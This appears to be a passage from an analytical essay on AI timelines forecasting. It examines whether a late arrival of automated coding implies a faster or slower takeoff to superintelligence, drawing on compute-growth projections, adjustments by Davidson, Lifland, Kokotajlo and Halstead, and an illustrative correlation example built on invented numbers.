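If AGI arrives late, there may be many more chips, but their number may be growing more slowly. Davidson expected that by then developers would have little room left to raise the share of chips used for training, and that hardware would be closer to its limits. Kokotajlo described a similar one-off gain from scaling up reinforcement learning. AI companies have done this rapidly since 2024, but they can't keep up that pace once reinforcement learning accounts for most of their training compute.

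Eli Lifland forecast this slowdown in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026 but recorded before the project's April update. Lifland said that investment and chip production couldn't keep growing at their current rates for long, and guessed that Anthropic's research staff had been at least tripling, which couldn't last either. Without AGI, Lifland expected both compute and staff to grow much more slowly in the 2030s.

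In a hypothetical case where compute grew fourfold a year until 2032 and by 50% a year after that, the stock of compute would be larger after 2032, but its annual growth rate would be lower.

| AC arrives at the start of | Compute relative to 2029 | Growth over the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1 | 64-fold |
| 2040 | about 1,600 | 3.4-fold |

The company in 2040 starts with far more compute, but its supply grows much less during takeoff. The later takeoff is slower if progress depends mainly on adding compute, but it could be faster if progress depends on how many experiments the company can run with a newly discovered method.

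There was little sign of a slowdown by mid-2026. The fourfold rate in the example is close to Epoch AI's early 2025 estimate for large training runs. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. The forecasters' median estimates of the current rate were lower, at five- to sevenfold, because they expected growth to slow soon. Halstead noted that the model's projections of compute and staff dated from December 2025, and that expectations for spending on AI infrastructure had risen since. More spending would mean more compute in 2040, but it would also make AC more likely to arrive before then.

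### What a late arrival reveals

Lifland gave another reason to expect early arrival to go with fast takeoff, describing the two as "quite correlated in our view". Much of the uncertainty about both comes from not knowing how much capability AI developers get for a given amount of compute and research. If AI fully automated coding within a year, that would suggest it hadn't taken much compute or research, so getting from there to superintelligence would probably take less too. By the same reasoning, a late arrival suggests that progress is hard and will stay hard.

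This argument is strong if AI arrives late because each step takes a lot of compute and research. It is weaker if AI arrives late because one idea was missing, since years of slow progress with the old methods are weak evidence of how quickly a new one will improve. Even then, early takeoffs might also benefit from new ideas. Kokotajlo expected new paradigms to follow soon after automation had greatly accelerated AI research.

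The likely effect of delay therefore depends on its cause:

| Cause of the late arrival | Compute in place | Likely takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI needs a lot of effective compute | Much more | Slower |
| Investment in chips stalls | Little more | Slower |
| Researchers find an essential method late | Much more | Possibly faster |
| Governments restrict AI research but not chip production | Much more | Possibly faster once restrictions end |

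The project's latest forecasts make the last case more important. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the project's forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The forecasters changed their views after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

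If they are right, technical obstacles are less likely to cause a long delay, and a late arrival would more often result from a decision to slow down. The model's runs don't cover that case because the project's forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. If a slowdown also limited chip production, less compute would accumulate.

### Abundant compute could bring the date forward

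Accumulated compute could also make AI arrive sooner, in which case less of it would be available when takeoff began. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson described a world "swimming in runtime compute", meaning computing power for running AI systems after training. If nobody could train AGI by about 2035, he expected enough of it to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI available.

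Developers could use that compute to get more out of weaker systems, for example by having them generate many answers and select the best. Davidson cited an OpenAI result in which choosing among 100 solutions improved performance on maths problems as much as making the model 30 times larger. He also imagined a training run of 10^34 FLOP, a hundredth of his best guess for what AGI would require. If developers ran the resulting AI on enough compute to run 100 billion AGIs, it might do as much work as one billion AGIs.

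Letting AI think for longer in this way brings full automation forward in the FTM, especially if AGI is hard to train. This makes it less likely that compute will grow for decades without producing AGI. The effect on takeoff duration is less clear. Extra runtime compute would shorten takeoff if it mainly helped AI with the hardest tasks, but if it also helped with the first 20% of tasks, takeoff would start earlier as well.

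A long delay despite abundant compute would therefore suggest that these techniques had failed and that AI lacked something that more compute couldn't replace. That fits Kokotajlo's case of a missing method better than it fits a steady increase in effective compute.

### How forecasters adjust the results

Davidson, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead have all adjusted their models' takeoff results to allow for factors the models leave out, but none has published an adjustment to the correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration.

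Davidson added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capabilities. Otherwise, he made takeoff about 30% longer to account for delays in using AI for research, moving workers to new tasks and gathering data. He applied these changes to the overall distribution of durations, regardless of arrival date.

In December 2025, Lifland adjusted the model's forecast to a later arrival but a faster takeoff. He moved the median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages. The table shows the changes to takeoff, with the last two rows calculated from the published figures.

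| Time from AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| 3 years or more, or never | 57% | 40% |

Lifland's main reason for expecting a faster takeoff was that the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. These effects take time to build up, so they matter most when takeoff would otherwise last several years. Lifland also thought AI companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needed less compute. Unknown errors in the model might mean that takeoff would be slower, but Lifland thought the reasons to expect a faster one were stronger.

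Forecasts can shift toward later arrival and faster takeoff without the two becoming negatively correlated. Adding two years to every arrival date and halving every takeoff duration, for example, would leave the correlation unchanged. But if slow takeoffs mostly follow late arrivals, speeding up only the slow ones would weaken the positive correlation, because early and late runs would then have more similar takeoff durations. In the AXRP interview, Lifland still thought long takeoffs were plausible, giving a median of two years from AC to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of about ten.

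Kokotajlo also moved some probability from slower takeoffs to faster ones and said he trusted the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates. He drew his takeoff distribution by eye and didn't say how it should differ between early and late arrivals. In August 2026 he adjusted the model's AC forecast only slightly and didn't return to the objection.

In the August adjustment, Halstead gave each run a maximum time from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) to represent the automation of hardware research. The maximum was chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. Each run also had a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to represent unknown bottlenecks.

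These limits don't depend on when AC arrives, but they can change the correlation. Suppose an early run has a two-year takeoff and a late run has a twelve-year one. The maximum leaves the early takeoff unchanged and shortens the late one to 7.25 years on average, so the difference falls from ten years to 5.25. The late takeoff is still slower on average, and reversing that order would take a different kind of adjustment.

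### How to test the objection

A model could represent the discovery of a missing method as an event with some chance of happening each year. Kokotajlo suggested something similar for forecasting coding ability, with new paradigms changing the slope of the trend. After the discovery, the model would need to give the new method its own software efficiency, starting low, and its own rate of diminishing returns. It would also have to track how much compute the method needs to train and run AI, because the more compute each AI researcher uses, the fewer the company can run.

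Runs that depend on a new method could have a large effect on the correlation even if they were a minority. Suppose, using invented numbers, that takeoff in ordinary runs begins in 2032 and lasts three years on average, with a correlation of 0.3 between start date and duration. In new-method runs, it begins in 2045 and lasts one year on average, with no correlation. The standard deviation of the start date is five years in both groups, while the standard deviation of the duration is three years in ordinary runs and one year in new-method runs.

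| Share of runs that need a new method | Correlation across all runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 20% | −0.03 |
| 30% | −0.11 |

In this example, the positive correlation still holds among ordinary runs, but it disappears across all runs combined when new-method runs make up slightly less than a fifth of the total. The modellers should therefore report takeoff durations separately for each cause of delay, including deliberate slowdowns.

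They would also need to avoid assuming that new methods improve quickly, since that would make late takeoffs fast by construction. A fairer test would draw the new method's starting efficiency and returns to research from wide ranges, then repeat the runs with the same discovery dates but the stock of chips frozen at an early level. If late takeoffs were fast only when chips had accumulated, that would support Kokotajlo's explanation. If they were equally fast with the smaller stock, the new method alone would account for the speed.
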